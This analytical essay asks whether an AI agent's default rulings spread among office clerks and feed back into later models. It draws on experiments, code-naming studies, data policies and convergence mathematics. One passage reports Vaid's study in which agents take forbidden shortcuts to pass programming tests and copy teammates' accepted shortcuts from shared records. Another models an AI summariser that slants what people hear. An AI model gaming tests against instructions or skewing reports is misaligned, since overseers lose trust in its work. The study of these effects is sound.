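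Refunds differ from the right-hand column in that almost everyone learns how to approve a claim. If every learner succeeded, random copying would leave the share at about three in eight on average, however many generations passed. Copying alone would then neither spread the agent's default through the office nor eliminate it, and something else would have to favour the default for it to spread.

One candidate is the agent's continued presence. In another version of the simulation, machines took part in every generation, and the choice of teacher mattered much less because there was always a machine to learn from. Most offices with agents work this way. If each recruit learns leniency from the agent's files, the office can appear to have a tradition even though no clerk has taught it to another. A manager would have to remove the agent to find out whether clerks were passing leniency on to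 each other.

Another candidate is a substitute for the score, such as the number of complaints. If one in five refused customers complains, a clerk who refuses 60 of her 100 late claims gets 12 complaints, and one who refuses 10 gets 2. Recruits don't see the extra payouts, so to them the second clerk looks better at the job. Recruits who judged by complaints would therefore tend to copy leniency, whether it came from an agent or a soft-hearted colleague, and would be less likely to copy an agent that refused by default.

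Any default could spread if recruits copy their fastest colleague. If the software lets a clerk accept the agent's ruling with one click but requires a written explanation to overrule it, the clerks who agree with the agent will close the most files. A recruit who copies one of them then copies the agent, whichever way it rules. The effect of a manager's approval is harder to predict. A manager who sees a weekly count of overruled decisions may praise the clerks who go along with the agent, while one who sees the payouts may praise the strictest clerk.

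An employer could test which of these influences matters by giving a lenient office an agent that refuses most late claims. If recruits became strict, the likely cause would be the agent's example or the time saved by agreeing with it. If they stayed lenient, complaints or the older clerks' habits would probably be the stronger influence.

An office can also hold on to a practice because its results are hard to see. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen asked chains of participants to build tall towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. In some chains, the experimenters measured each tower as soon as it was finished. In others, they waited five minutes and tested its stability first, which made it harder for builders to guess whether a new idea would work. Designs within these chains resembled one another more, and the towers hardly grew taller from one generation to the next. The builders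 seem to have copied their predecessors more closely because experimenting was risky.

This is consistent with the simulation. When people can't see what works, they are less likely to replace a familiar practice, even when the alternative is better. An ambiguous ruling may therefore spread slowly at first. But if it became the usual practice in an office, clerks would have little evidence to argue against it.

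### How reasons get lost

A recruit learns by watching, but someone usually also tells her how the office handles things, and busy people keep explanations short. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025) examines how such shortening affects advice as people pass it on.

The participants read about an island inhabited by "Hibbles" and "Glerks". In one of five scenarios, purple berries were poisonous to Glerks, but the text included no rule against eating them. Each participant imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote down what they would teach their child, then rated several statements about the berries from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Each participant in the next generation knew only what one person from the previous generation had written. The researchers collected 368 complete chains, each four generations long.

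Participants passed on the instruction more reliably than the reason for it. More and more summaries amounted to "don't eat the purple berries", with no mention of poison. Participants who received only the instruction had no explanation to pass on, so a lost explanation rarely came back.

Avoiding the berries also changed from a precaution into a rule of the group, although nobody had decided to make one. Agreement that eating them was forbidden rose from 3.48 among people who had only read the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks were punished for eating them rose from 3.21 to 3.82. Both averages started just below the midpoint of the scale and ended above it. People still thought the berries were unsafe, though slightly less firmly.

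Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring the second half of Bicchieri's definition, because the participants said what they thought the group demanded. It suggests how an agent's ruling could become an expectation. The first clerk tells a recruit that most late claims follow late deliveries, and that a refusal costs more than the refund. The recruit tells the next one only, "We approve late claims." The third clerk never hears the reasons, and may think that a colleague who refuses a late claim is doing something wrong.

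The clerk persuaded by the agent's reasons would have changed her mind if deliveries had improved. The third clerk has no such reason to reconsider, so shortening could turn a personal conviction into a norm and also make it less responsive to facts.

The study's setting limits how far its findings apply to an office. The participants made no decisions, the creatures were imaginary, and all five original scenarios warned against a danger to the person acting. A warning about poison probably becomes a prohibition more easily than advice to be generous does. Recruits can also ask why, which the participants couldn't. If the agent writes its reasons into every file, the office has a record of them even if people pass on a shortened explanation, but the record helps only if somebody reads it.

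People who pass on an agent's ruling may leave out the agent's role as well as the reasons. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* describes an earlier experiment by Nicolas Claidière and colleagues in which people accepted the answer to a logic problem because an expert had given it, but used poor logical arguments when they passed it on. A clerk who got a ruling from the agent might likewise tell a recruit something about winter parcels and never mention the software. If someone later asked the recruit whether AI had influenced her, she would honestly say no.

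### Names in computer code

Outside the laboratory, the working convention researchers have measured best is how programmers name things in their code. A programmer can name the maximum permitted length "max_length" (snake case), "maxLength" (camel case) or just "m", and the program will run the same way. Teams still care which style they use, because consistent names make code easier to read, and each programming language has its own customs. Researchers can inspect millions of projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code in folders called repositories.

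Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, collected about a million files from 22,074 repositories linked to scientific papers from 2020 to 2025. The share of Python functions with snake-case names rose from 40.7 per cent in early 2023 to 49.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The researchers also had language models solve programming-contest problems. The models used snake case more often than people had in solutions from before 2020, and generally chose longer names.

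Nine percentage points in two and a half years is a large shift for a habit of this kind, but AI may not account for all of it. Some of the trends began before language models were widely used, and others went against the models' preferences. In C and C++, for example, variable names became shorter over the period, although all the models tested preferred longer ones.

Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, asked whether projects had become more alike across a range of software far wider than science. For the main comparison, they analysed nearly 1.1 million repositories in six programming languages, created between 2015 and September 2025. They described the names in each repository with a profile of 27 numbers, such as the names' average length and the share in snake case. They measured diversity as the average distance between the profiles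 of two repositories created in the same quarter.

In Python, that distance fell by 19.7 per cent between the first quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, after staying fairly steady for much of the earlier period. The most recent projects in the other five languages were also more alike, and in several languages the clearest decline began around 2023 or 2024. But diversity in JavaScript had already fallen once and recovered before its latest fall, and in TypeScript it had been rising strongly. Naming styles evidently converge and diverge for reasons unrelated to AI.

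Tamura and Tsugawa also compared new projects whose change logs mentioned an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Claude with projects whose logs did not. The projects that mentioned AI used longer names in all six languages and followed each language's customary style more often. In Rust, 78 per cent of their function names were in snake case, compared with 66 per cent in the other projects. In TypeScript, where camel case is the custom, 74 per cent were in camel case, compared with 61 per cent. If AI tools caused these differences, they pushed each language further towards its own majority style rather than imposing one style on all six. A refund agent that worked the same way would move every retailer towards the trade's usual practice, which could still erase the differences between three offices of one firm.

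### Alike overall, still different locally

Tamura and Tsugawa then examined whether programmers who work together still resembled each other. They built a network of about nine million GitHub users and linked any two who had contributed code to the same repository, leaving out projects with more than 20 contributors. In five of the six languages, projects tended to be less alike as the distance between their owners in the network grew from one step to three. This order persisted among recent projects even as the differences between projects shrank. Rust, the sixth language, showed no consistent order.

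Overall convergence and local variation therefore need to be measured separately. For example, two clerks picked at random from the whole retailer might differ by 30 points in their approval rates, and two from the same office by 10. A few years later, the gaps might be 15 and 5. Both gaps have halved, but the company-wide gap is still three times the gap within an office. Someone who looked only at the company-wide gap would conclude that the agent was replacing local norms, while someone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that nothing had changed.

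The result weakens the simplest version of the worry, that a shared model eliminates local practice. Colleagues may keep influencing each other while all moving towards a common default. But in three of the languages, the absolute gap between close and distant programmers appears to have narrowed recently, after widening in some earlier years. A customer who wants to know whether it matters which office handles her claim would care about that gap rather than the ratio.

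Local resemblance can also arise without local learning. Programmers may choose collaborators who already write as they do, or reuse parts of the same code. A team might also give its coding agent one shared set of instructions, which would lead the agent to produce the local style. Models can follow a style they are shown. When Xu and colleagues gave models a human solution in Python to revise, the revisions scored 0.50 to 0.85 for similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. Solutions written from scratch scored 0.21 to 0.27. This is more encouraging than the grid-world experiments, in which models learned little from watching others comply, and it suggests that agents may preserve local customs better when those customs are already recorded.

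Neither study can separate programmers who learned a new style from those who let a model write the code. Xu and colleagues did not measure how much of the code came from models. Tamura and Tsugawa could detect AI tools only from mentions in logs, which they found in 0.8 to 6.1 per cent of eligible new projects, depending on the language. Many people surely use such tools without saying so. The decline in diversity could come entirely from generated code, without any change in programmers' own habits.

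Dating the code is difficult too. The researchers grouped projects by creation date but analysed the files as they were at the time of download. In about two thirds of the older projects they checked, the latest recorded change was in the same quarter as the project's creation. In the rest, later edits could have brought newer habits, or newer models, into an older group.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by collecting code that people write without assistance, such as on a whiteboard in a job interview, and comparing it over several years. They would also have to find out whom each programmer had learned from. Even then, names are an easy case because they are mostly a convention, in Bicchieri's terms. Clerks' interests conflict over refunds, so they should find it harder to agree on rulings.

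The text in a repository is the same whether a programmer has adopted a model's style or pasted in its output, and later models train partly on public code.

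## How workplace decisions get back into AI models

Refund files likewise don't show the agent's part in a decision. Suppose a customer returns a coat on day 41. The agent recommends approval because the parcel arrived late, a clerk in the formerly strict office accepts, and the claim closes under her name. Anyone who opens the file later sees only that a clerk there approved a claim eleven days past the limit. The fifth premise is that decisions like this one reach later models.

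The decision could reach an AI model by a fast route or a slow one. The agent, or another copy of it, could read the file next week while deciding a similar claim, without retraining. Or, months later, a developer could train a new model on data that includes the decision, mixed with material from thousands of other organisations.

### Agents that read old cases

An agent that can search the claims database may look for similar cases before it rules. It may also keep notes between tasks and share them with other agents. At first this could protect local practice, because most of the old files in the 40 per cent office are refusals. But the agent adds its own rulings to the records as it works. In the earlier example, the agent closed two thirds of the late claims, so an agent that consulted only the recent files would mostly be reading its own rulings. Of those files, 73 per cent were approvals,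 although the clerks had not changed their habits.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how readily agents copy what they find in shared records. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 submissions, about four fifths of them by one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on programming problems they could not fully pass legitimately, and their instructions forbade shortcuts. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' submissions, usually with each one marked as accepted or rejected.

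Of agents working alone, 7 per cent took a shortcut. In teams, 94 per cent did so once the record showed a teammate's shortcut as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only legitimate work. That gap probably overstates the effect of the record, because the entries came from live teammates, and a problem that led one agent to take a shortcut may well have led the next to do the same. The effect was still large when Vaid controlled what the record contained. A single accepted shortcut raised the rate from 44 to 96 per cent for the same model, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never took a shortcut, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted one, it reported the problem instead.

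The record may have shown agents what the team tolerated, or it may just have given them a method that worked. Vaid partly separated these explanations by changing only how the record described the shortcut. When Vaid added a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. The drop suggests that approval matters, though much of the remaining copying may have occurred because the method worked. An agent doesn't need an example to learn how to approve a refund, so only the effect of approval clearly carries over to the retailer. But Vaid's agents had to disregard an explicit instruction, whereas approving a late claim breaks no rule, so even Claude Opus 5.5, which ignored forbidden precedents, might follow a permitted one.

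Marking a decision as wrong did not stop agents from copying it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 shortcuts, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also took a shortcut. A retailer could have similar trouble if head office overturned an approval but left the file where agents could find it.

The name on the file may also affect whether agents copy a decision. Agents copied a shortcut in all 84 cases when the record attributed it to a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when it attributed the same shortcut to their own earlier attempt. The agent proposed approving the coat claim, but the file carries the clerk's name.

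Other results suggest that accepted shortcuts have less influence when they are passed on only through written notes. When agents faced a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted shortcut the first time took one again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Notes about refunds might have more influence, because a rule such as "approve if the parcel was late" fits on one line and applies directly to the next claim.

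An agent also has to find a case before copying it. In the experiment from *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), one agent posts in a team chat about how it dealt with a faulty test, and its teammates see the post only if they choose to open the chat. Likewise, the coat claim will have no effect on an agent whose search never returns it.

### What developers may train on

Whether the claim can take the slow route depends first on the retailer's contract. By default, Anthropic does not train on business customers' inputs or outputs, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. OpenAI announced the same default in March 2023 for its API, which businesses use to connect their own software to its models. Under terms like these, the developer does not train its next model on the coat claim, even though the current model has processed it.

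Anthropic may still train on a conversation if a clerk presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or if the business opts in, for example by joining Anthropic's Development Partner Program. Clerks probably press the buttons when a ruling seems unusually good or plainly wrong, so the feedback would under-represent the routine approvals that make up a default.

A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data policies* allows the company to train new models on data from consumer accounts (Free, Pro and Max) when the user's training setting is on. A clerk who pastes a customer's letter into her personal account and asks what would be fair may supply training data that her employer's contract would have excluded.

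The consumer terms also cover Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic can train on a programmer's sessions on a personal account with the setting on, but not, by default, on sessions on a company account. Many programmers also publish their code. Habits in naming variables may therefore get back into models more easily than decisions about refunds.

A developer's promise not to train on business data does not restrict what the retailer does with its own records. The retailer could train a smaller model on its claims database, since thousands of past claims with rulings attached would look like ideal training data. The new model could then learn the old agent's default from the clerks' approvals.

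### Recording staff at work

An employer can also collect its staff's decisions on purpose. In April 2026, Meta told employees in the United States that it was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional snapshots of their screens. It planned to use the recordings to build agents that perform work tasks on their own, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The company said internally that its models still lacked basic computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus.

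Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) describes a petition against the programme that drew more than 1,800 signatures. Employees worried that the software would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that they were training their replacements. Then an engineer discovered that the recordings, which included private conversations, were accessible across the company. Meta paused the programme in June, according to Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026). By September it was still suspended, though not cancelled, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. The company has not explained whether it trained any model on the recordings.

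Meta wanted its models to learn how to use menus, not how to judge cases. But a recording of a clerk who opens the coat claim, selects "approve" and closes the file shows her decision as well as her mouse movements. A model trained to imitate the whole sequence might learn both, but little of her reasoning.

Such recordings would also become less independent of AI as agents took over more of the work. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta's technology chief foresees agents doing most of the work while staff direct and review them. Recordings of those staff would mostly show people responding to agents' proposals.

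### People paid to write and grade examples

Developers also pay people to produce training data. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how about 40 contractors helped train a model to follow instructions. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests for the model to imitate, and ranked several of the model's own answers to other requests. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and the researchers used its predictions as the reward when training the first model further. Two contractors agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons, so the outcome often depended on who did the ranking.

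Experts can also write the criteria that a model uses to grade answers. In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a test for which 262 doctors helped write criteria for answers in 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts points. Developers can use similar criteria as a reward in training.

An experienced refund clerk hired for such a project might write "gives the customer credit for a late delivery: 5 points". If she had spent the past two years approving claims beside an agent, her criterion could pass the agent's default on to a model whose developer had never seen the retailer's files. The contract would not prevent this, because the model would be learning from her judgement rather than the retailer's data. Whether clerks have internalised the agent's rulings matters most for this route.

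Experts may also start from a model's draft, since checking one looks quicker than starting from nothing. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how such drafts affect the result. They recruited 410 people online, who completed more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group discussions in New York about community resources and covid vaccination, and annotators chose which of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", applied to each excerpt. In a preliminary test without model suggestions, annotators' agreement was low to moderate, so many of these labels are reasonable stand-ins for ambiguous cases.

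Five people judged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, each in a different form: a plain list, a list described as coming from AI, or labels already highlighted on the screen. In the table below, the first two rows cover all three forms of suggestion, and the last two cover only the plain list.

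| Measure | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that a majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

Annotators still accepted most of the suggestions when told they came from AI. In all three groups, the majority accepted at least 81 per cent of GPT-4's labels, and the groups differed by no more than six points. Annotators also found the suggestions about equally helpful however they were presented.

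The first row exaggerates how much each person changed, because a majority vote enlarges small shifts. If five people each independently had a 45 per cent chance of choosing a label, that label would win a majority 41 per cent of the time. If each had a 70 per cent chance, it would win 84 per cent of the time. A 25-point rise in each person's chance of choosing the label could therefore produce roughly the doubling in the table, although real labels vary more than this calculation assumes. The enlarged figure still matters for training if the developer keeps only the majority's answer.

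GPT-4's score is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of the model's labels that people also chose with the share of people's labels that the model found. GPT-4 labelled each excerpt only once, so its labels are the same in both columns. Its score rose by 0.32 because the human labels used to score it had moved closer to its own. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79, when annotators had seen its suggestions. The two models agreed more with each other (0.62) than either did with unaided people, so a developer could not have found the problem by comparing the two models' labels.

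Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. Annotators with suggestions took longer per excerpt, averaging 66 to 79 seconds versus 54, though they also had an extra question to answer. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group and felt more confident about the task. For some labels, they may have adopted GPT-4's interpretation. GPT-4's score for "health education and support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the model's labels had reflected a different concept from the one people used.

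The participants were crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the subject, and experts might overrule a model more often. The study also didn't ask them to label anything afterwards without suggestions, so it measured reliance but not internalisation. That matters less here than for the third premise, because reliance is enough to change a dataset. But nobody trained a model on these labels, so the study doesn't show the decisions reaching a later model.

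Refund decisions could follow a similar pattern. Suppose experts check an agent's rulings on 1,000 late claims before a developer uses them as examples. The agent approves 90 per cent. Working alone, the experts would approve 50 per cent, and their choices would be unrelated to the agent's, so the two would agree half the time. If the experts instead accept the agent's ruling on a random 70 per cent of claims and judge only the rest themselves, the approval rate in the data rises from 50 to 78 per cent, and their agreement with the agent rises from 50 to 85 per cent. The developer may then conclude that the agent is good at refunds.

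### Learning trade-offs from people

Some researchers want agents to learn from the people around them. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies agents that have to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Instead of fixing the balance in advance, a developer could let an agent learn it from what people reward, which the paper calls *socialisation*.

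In their model, many copies of an agent face the same situation. People reward one of two actions, the same one for every copy. The copies that chose it multiply and the others disappear. To apply this to refunds, let the two actions be approving and refusing. If people reward approval with probability *p*, and a share *f* of the copies approve, the population's long-run growth rate is

log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

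where *m* is the number of copies that each successful one leaves. This is highest when *f* equals *p*. If people reward approval 80 per cent of the time, the population grows fastest when 80 per cent of its copies approve. A single copy would do better by always approving, since it would then earn a reward 80 per cent of the time instead of 68. But a population in which every copy approved would die out the first time people rewarded a refusal.

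An agent seldom knows *p* beforehand, so it has to count. If people have rewarded approval *a* times and refusal *b* times in one kind of situation, an agent that started without a preference approves with probability

(*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 2).

With enough experience, this approaches *p*. If the retailer's agent treated the office as part of the situation, it could then approve about 80 per cent of late claims in one office and 40 per cent in another. If it pooled claims from three offices of equal size, it would learn 50 per cent and apply that rate everywhere.

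The method requires that situations recur, that the agent recognise them, and that it observe accurately which action people reward. What people reward must also be independent of what the agents do. Brennan and colleagues state this last condition as a formal assumption, and it fails if clerks copy the agent.

Take an agent that approves 90 per cent of claims in an office that rewards approval 40 per cent of the time. The model measures the mismatch as

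*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)),

which here is about 0.75. In the long run, each round would leave a population of such agents less than half as large, relative to one that matched the office. The mismatch would disappear if the agent learned to approve 40 per cent. It would also disappear if the agent stayed at 90 per cent and the clerks came to reward approval 90 per cent of the time. The formula gives zero in both cases, much as GPT-4's score rose when the annotators moved towards its labels.

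Brennan and colleagues recommend that socialisation continue after deployment, because people's trade-offs change, and that the people concerned keep deciding which copies survive. This advice is sensible if those people form their views independently, but clerks who judge an agent after deployment have been working beside it. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out agents that change the criteria by which people judge them, and that, depending on the environment, socialisation can teach bad behaviour as effectively as good. An agent could change the clerks' criteria without manipulating them, simply because it closed most of the files they read.

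The way a developer trains on people's reactions also affects what an agent learns. In experiments with small neural networks, one network learned to predict which action people would reward and kept training on its whole history. Its choices came close to the human frequencies. Networks that learned to repeat their own rewarded actions moved towards always taking whichever action people rewarded more often. In an office that rewarded approval 60 per cent of the time, the second method would push an agent towards approving everything, and could turn the clerks' mild preference into a fixed default.

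Brennan and colleagues also tested whether later training that rewarded the networks only for completing tasks could undo what they had learned. The network that predicted rewards and kept training on its whole history broke the rules only 12 per cent of the time after 21 rounds of this training in each situation. Similar networks that trained only on the newest data broke them more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four rounds. Keeping old claims in the training data might also help to preserve what clerks did before the agent came. In formal models of convergence, the weight given to old and new data can change the outcome. Brennan and colleagues have proposed an experiment to test whether language models behave like these networks.

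### What exclusions and filters would stop

Most refund decisions will probably never enter a developer's training data. Terms for business customers exclude many of them, and developers clean the rest and discard much of it. A single approved refund for a coat would also have no noticeable effect among the huge number of examples used in pretraining.

Quantity matters less in post-training, where a handful of examples can have a visible effect, as in the metaphor experiments. A few hundred expert-approved refund rulings could plausibly influence a model more than a large archive in its pretraining data. The objection is therefore stronger against the idea that ordinary case files influence models through sheer volume than against examples that a developer has deliberately chosen.

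Filters also work best when someone can tell good data from bad, which is hard with rulings on ambiguous claims. A developer might keep only the rulings on which several reviewers agree, but this could favour the model's own suggestions. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, all five people chose 8 per cent of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, and 28 to 38 per cent when they had seen the model's suggestions. If a developer mixed equal amounts of both kinds of data and kept only the GPT-4 labels that all five people had chosen, 78 to 83 per cent of those labels would come from people who had seen the suggestions.

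Selection can also keep the clerks' influence out entirely. A developer may reject examples that conflict with its written principles, or restore its preferred default in every new model. The fifth premise would then be false for that developer, because nothing the clerks did would affect later models. The retailer's offices would still receive the same default.

None of these exclusions affects the fast route, because a developer's rules about training data do not apply when the retailer's agent searches the retailer's own database. If the retailer replaces the agent with a newer model next spring, the new model can find the coat claim, approved under the clerk's name, on its first day.

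## What the mathematics says about convergence

The sixth premise is that people and models settle on the agents' defaults. This does not follow from the first five, even though an agent that approves 90 per cent of late claims influences the clerks whose decisions then help to train the next agent. The premise makes two claims, that the three offices become alike and that the practice they come to share is the agent's. In formal models, the offices can become alike without adopting the agent's practice, and they can stay different even when every clerk copies the agent to some extent. The outcome depends mostly on whether clerks keep a view of their own and whether anything keeps the default fixed.

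### Three offices and one agent

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, modelled writers who use AI writing assistants. They describe each writer's style as a list of frequencies, such as how often the writer uses certain phrases. A late claim has only two outcomes, so for the refund offices a single number, the share of claims approved, can replace the list. The model then needs these quantities:

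| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | The share of late claims an office approves now | Changes over time |
| *r* | The office's *anchor*, the share it would approve without the agent | 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 |
| *q* | The share the agent approves | 0.9 at first |
| *λ* | The *conformity weight*, or how strongly the agent pulls the office's practice, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 |
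| *α* | How much of the way to its target an office moves in one round | Anything above 0 |
| *β* | How much of the old model carries over into the new one | 0 unless stated |
| *w* | The office's share of the new model's training data | One third each |

In each round, an office's approval rate changes according to

new *p* = (1 − *α*)*p* + *α*[(1 − *λ*)*r* + *λq*].

The expression in square brackets is the office's target, a compromise between its anchor and the agent's rate. *α* affects how soon the office reaches that target but not the target itself.

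If the developer never changes the agent, the office with an anchor of 0.8 settles at 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.86, and the other two settle at 0.70 and 0.66. The gap between the most and least generous offices shrinks from 0.50 to 0.20 and stays there. It would close completely only if every office had a conformity weight of 1.

The weight of 0.6 is invented, but a retailer could measure its own. If an office starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.7 while working with an agent at 0.9, it has closed 0.3 of the initial 0.5 gap, so its weight is 0.6.

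### When new models learn from the offices

Now suppose that the developer trains each new model on the offices' decisions. The agent's rate then changes too:

new *q* = *βq* + (1 − *β*) × (average of the offices' rates, weighted by *w*).

Once the rates stop changing, *q* must equal the offices' average rate. That average is 0.4 times the average anchor (0.5) plus 0.6 times *q*, so *q* = 0.2 + 0.6*q*, which gives *q* = 0.5. The offices settle at 0.62, 0.46 and 0.42.

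In this version, the loop moves practice away from the original default. If the offices adjust fully before each new model arrives, successive agents approve late claims at rates of 0.90, 0.74, 0.64, 0.59, 0.55 and 0.53. The default entered the system only with the first agent, but the clerks add their own views every time they rule.

The gap between the offices is still 0.20, because both versions multiply the difference between any two anchors by 0.4. Retraining has moved all three offices down by the same amount.

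Carrying over part of the old model only delays this. With *β* at 0.5, the fifth replacement has an approval rate of 0.63 instead of 0.53, but the rate still converges to 0.5. Adding claims the agent closed on its own to the training data would have a similar effect, because they contain the old model's decisions. If they made up two thirds of the data, the fifth replacement would still have an approval rate of 0.70.

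Clerks who resist the agent have the most influence on later models. When conformity weights differ, the model settles at an average of the anchors, with each office weighted by *w*(1 − *λ*). If the lenient office has a conformity weight of only 0.1 and the others stay at 0.6, it has 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4), or 53 per cent, of the influence, though it supplies a third of the data. The model then settles at 0.59 instead of 0.50, and the strictest office ends at 0.47 instead of 0.42. An office that matched the agent almost perfectly would have almost no influence, however many claims it processed, because its decisions would barely change what the model already did.

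When offices conform unequally, retraining can also change the gap between them. If the lenient office resists, retraining widens the gap from 0.15 with a fixed agent to 0.31. If the strictest office resists instead, retraining narrows it from 0.50 to 0.27. In simulations by Thejaswi and colleagues, 100 writers with randomly chosen conformity weights ended up less diverse when the shared model learned from them than when it stayed fixed. They warn that which case ends up less diverse depends on the starting values.

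The model was built for writing style and leaves out colleagues, managers and everything else that shapes practice. It also treats anchors as fixed. For the refund offices, fixed anchors amount to assuming that the third premise is false, since clerks whose anchors do not change have not internalised anything.

### Pinned defaults and moving anchors

Two extensions, worked out here for the refund example, bring the model closer to the original worry. Thejaswi and colleagues do not make either one.

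The first is a *pinned default*, one that the developer restores in each new model whatever the new data show. Let the pinned rate of 0.9 have a weight of 0.2 in each new model and the offices' average rate a weight of 0.8. The offices' average is still 0.2 + 0.6*q*, so

*q* = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.6*q*) = 0.34 + 0.48*q*.

This gives *q* = 0.34 / 0.52, or about 0.65, and the offices settle at about 0.71, 0.55 and 0.51. The model has moved 38 per cent of the way from the offices' average anchor to the default, although the developer gave the default a weight of 20 per cent. The shift is larger than that weight because clerks partly copy the default and their decisions then return it to the training data.

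The second change lets anchors drift towards practice, which is how internalisation would look in this model. After each round, an office's anchor moves a share *d* of the way towards what the office actually does:

new *r* = (1 − *d*)*r* + *dp*.

An anchor stops moving only when *r* = *p*. Substituting this into the office's target gives *p* = 0.4*p* + 0.6*q*, so *p* = *q* and every office must match the agent. The offices' average rate is then also *q*, so the pinned agent's equation becomes *q* = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8*q*, whose only solution is *q* = 0.9.

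The system does converge to 0.9. Every new rate is an average of existing rates and the pinned 0.9, so no rate can move further from 0.9 than the furthest existing rate. The agent passes the pull of 0.9 on to every office, and nothing pulls steadily the other way. The rates converge to 0.9 for any pin and any drift above zero.

Without a pin, moving anchors still make the offices identical. If the anchors move a tenth of the way towards practice with each new model, everything ends up at about 0.55 rather than 0.9. The table compares the five cases.

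| Case | Agent | Offices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed agent, fixed anchors | 0.90 | 0.86, 0.70, 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Retrained agent, fixed anchors | 0.50 | 0.62, 0.46, 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Retrained agent with a pinned default, fixed anchors | 0.65 | 0.71, 0.55, 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Retrained agent, moving anchors | 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0 |
| Retrained agent with a pinned default, moving anchors | 0.90 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0 |

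Only the last case fully produces the sixth premise. Internalisation makes the offices converge, and the pin determines what they converge on. A fixed agent would have the same effect as a pin, because its default never changes either.

The last case can also take a long time. If anchors move a tenth of the way at each replacement, the agent's rate first falls, reaching 0.69 at the fifth replacement, as the offices' old views enter the data. It returns to 0.80 only around the fortieth, which is twenty years at two new models a year. By then the offices differ by less than two percentage points, so they become alike much sooner than they reach 0.9. If anchors moved half the way each time, the agent would be back at 0.80 by the eighth replacement. The experiments on lasting influence suggest that people's unaided judgement can move, but none measured how far it would move over several generations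 of models.

If the anchors move, the change would also be harder to undo. An office that loses its agent goes back to its anchor, which by then may be close to 0.9.

A default can also persist even if no developer holds it fixed. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who communicate through a fixed AI system that slants what they tell each other, and the bias grows as the exchange goes on. A simple version for the refund offices shows how this could happen. Suppose clerks give a weight of 0.6 to a summary of their colleagues' decisions, and the agent writing the summary always overstates the approval rate by 5 percentage points. The higher rate goes into the next summary, which adds another 5 points. The average approval rate settles 0.6 / 0.4 × 5 = 7.5 points above the average anchor, without any retraining.

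### Consensus and the speed of retraining

The contrast between fixed and moving anchors comes from older mathematics. In 1974, Morris DeGroot modelled people who repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of their contacts' beliefs. If the network is well enough connected, they all end up with the same belief. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a permanent pull towards each person's initial opinion, and their model usually ends in stable disagreement. The first three cases in the table resemble Friedkin and Johnsen's model, and the fourth resembles DeGroot's.

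*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI system to DeGroot's model. People average what they hear from each other with the AI's output, and the AI keeps updating towards a weighted average of what people believe. Everyone again reaches a consensus, which is a weighted average of people's initial beliefs. The AI starts without a view of its own, so it affects the consensus only by changing how much each person's initial belief counts.

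Acemoglu and colleagues judge whether the AI helps by comparing the consensus with the plain average of everyone's initial information, which is the best available estimate of the truth in their model. Although late refunds have no true approval rate, an employer might still care about this benchmark because it gives every clerk's original view equal weight.

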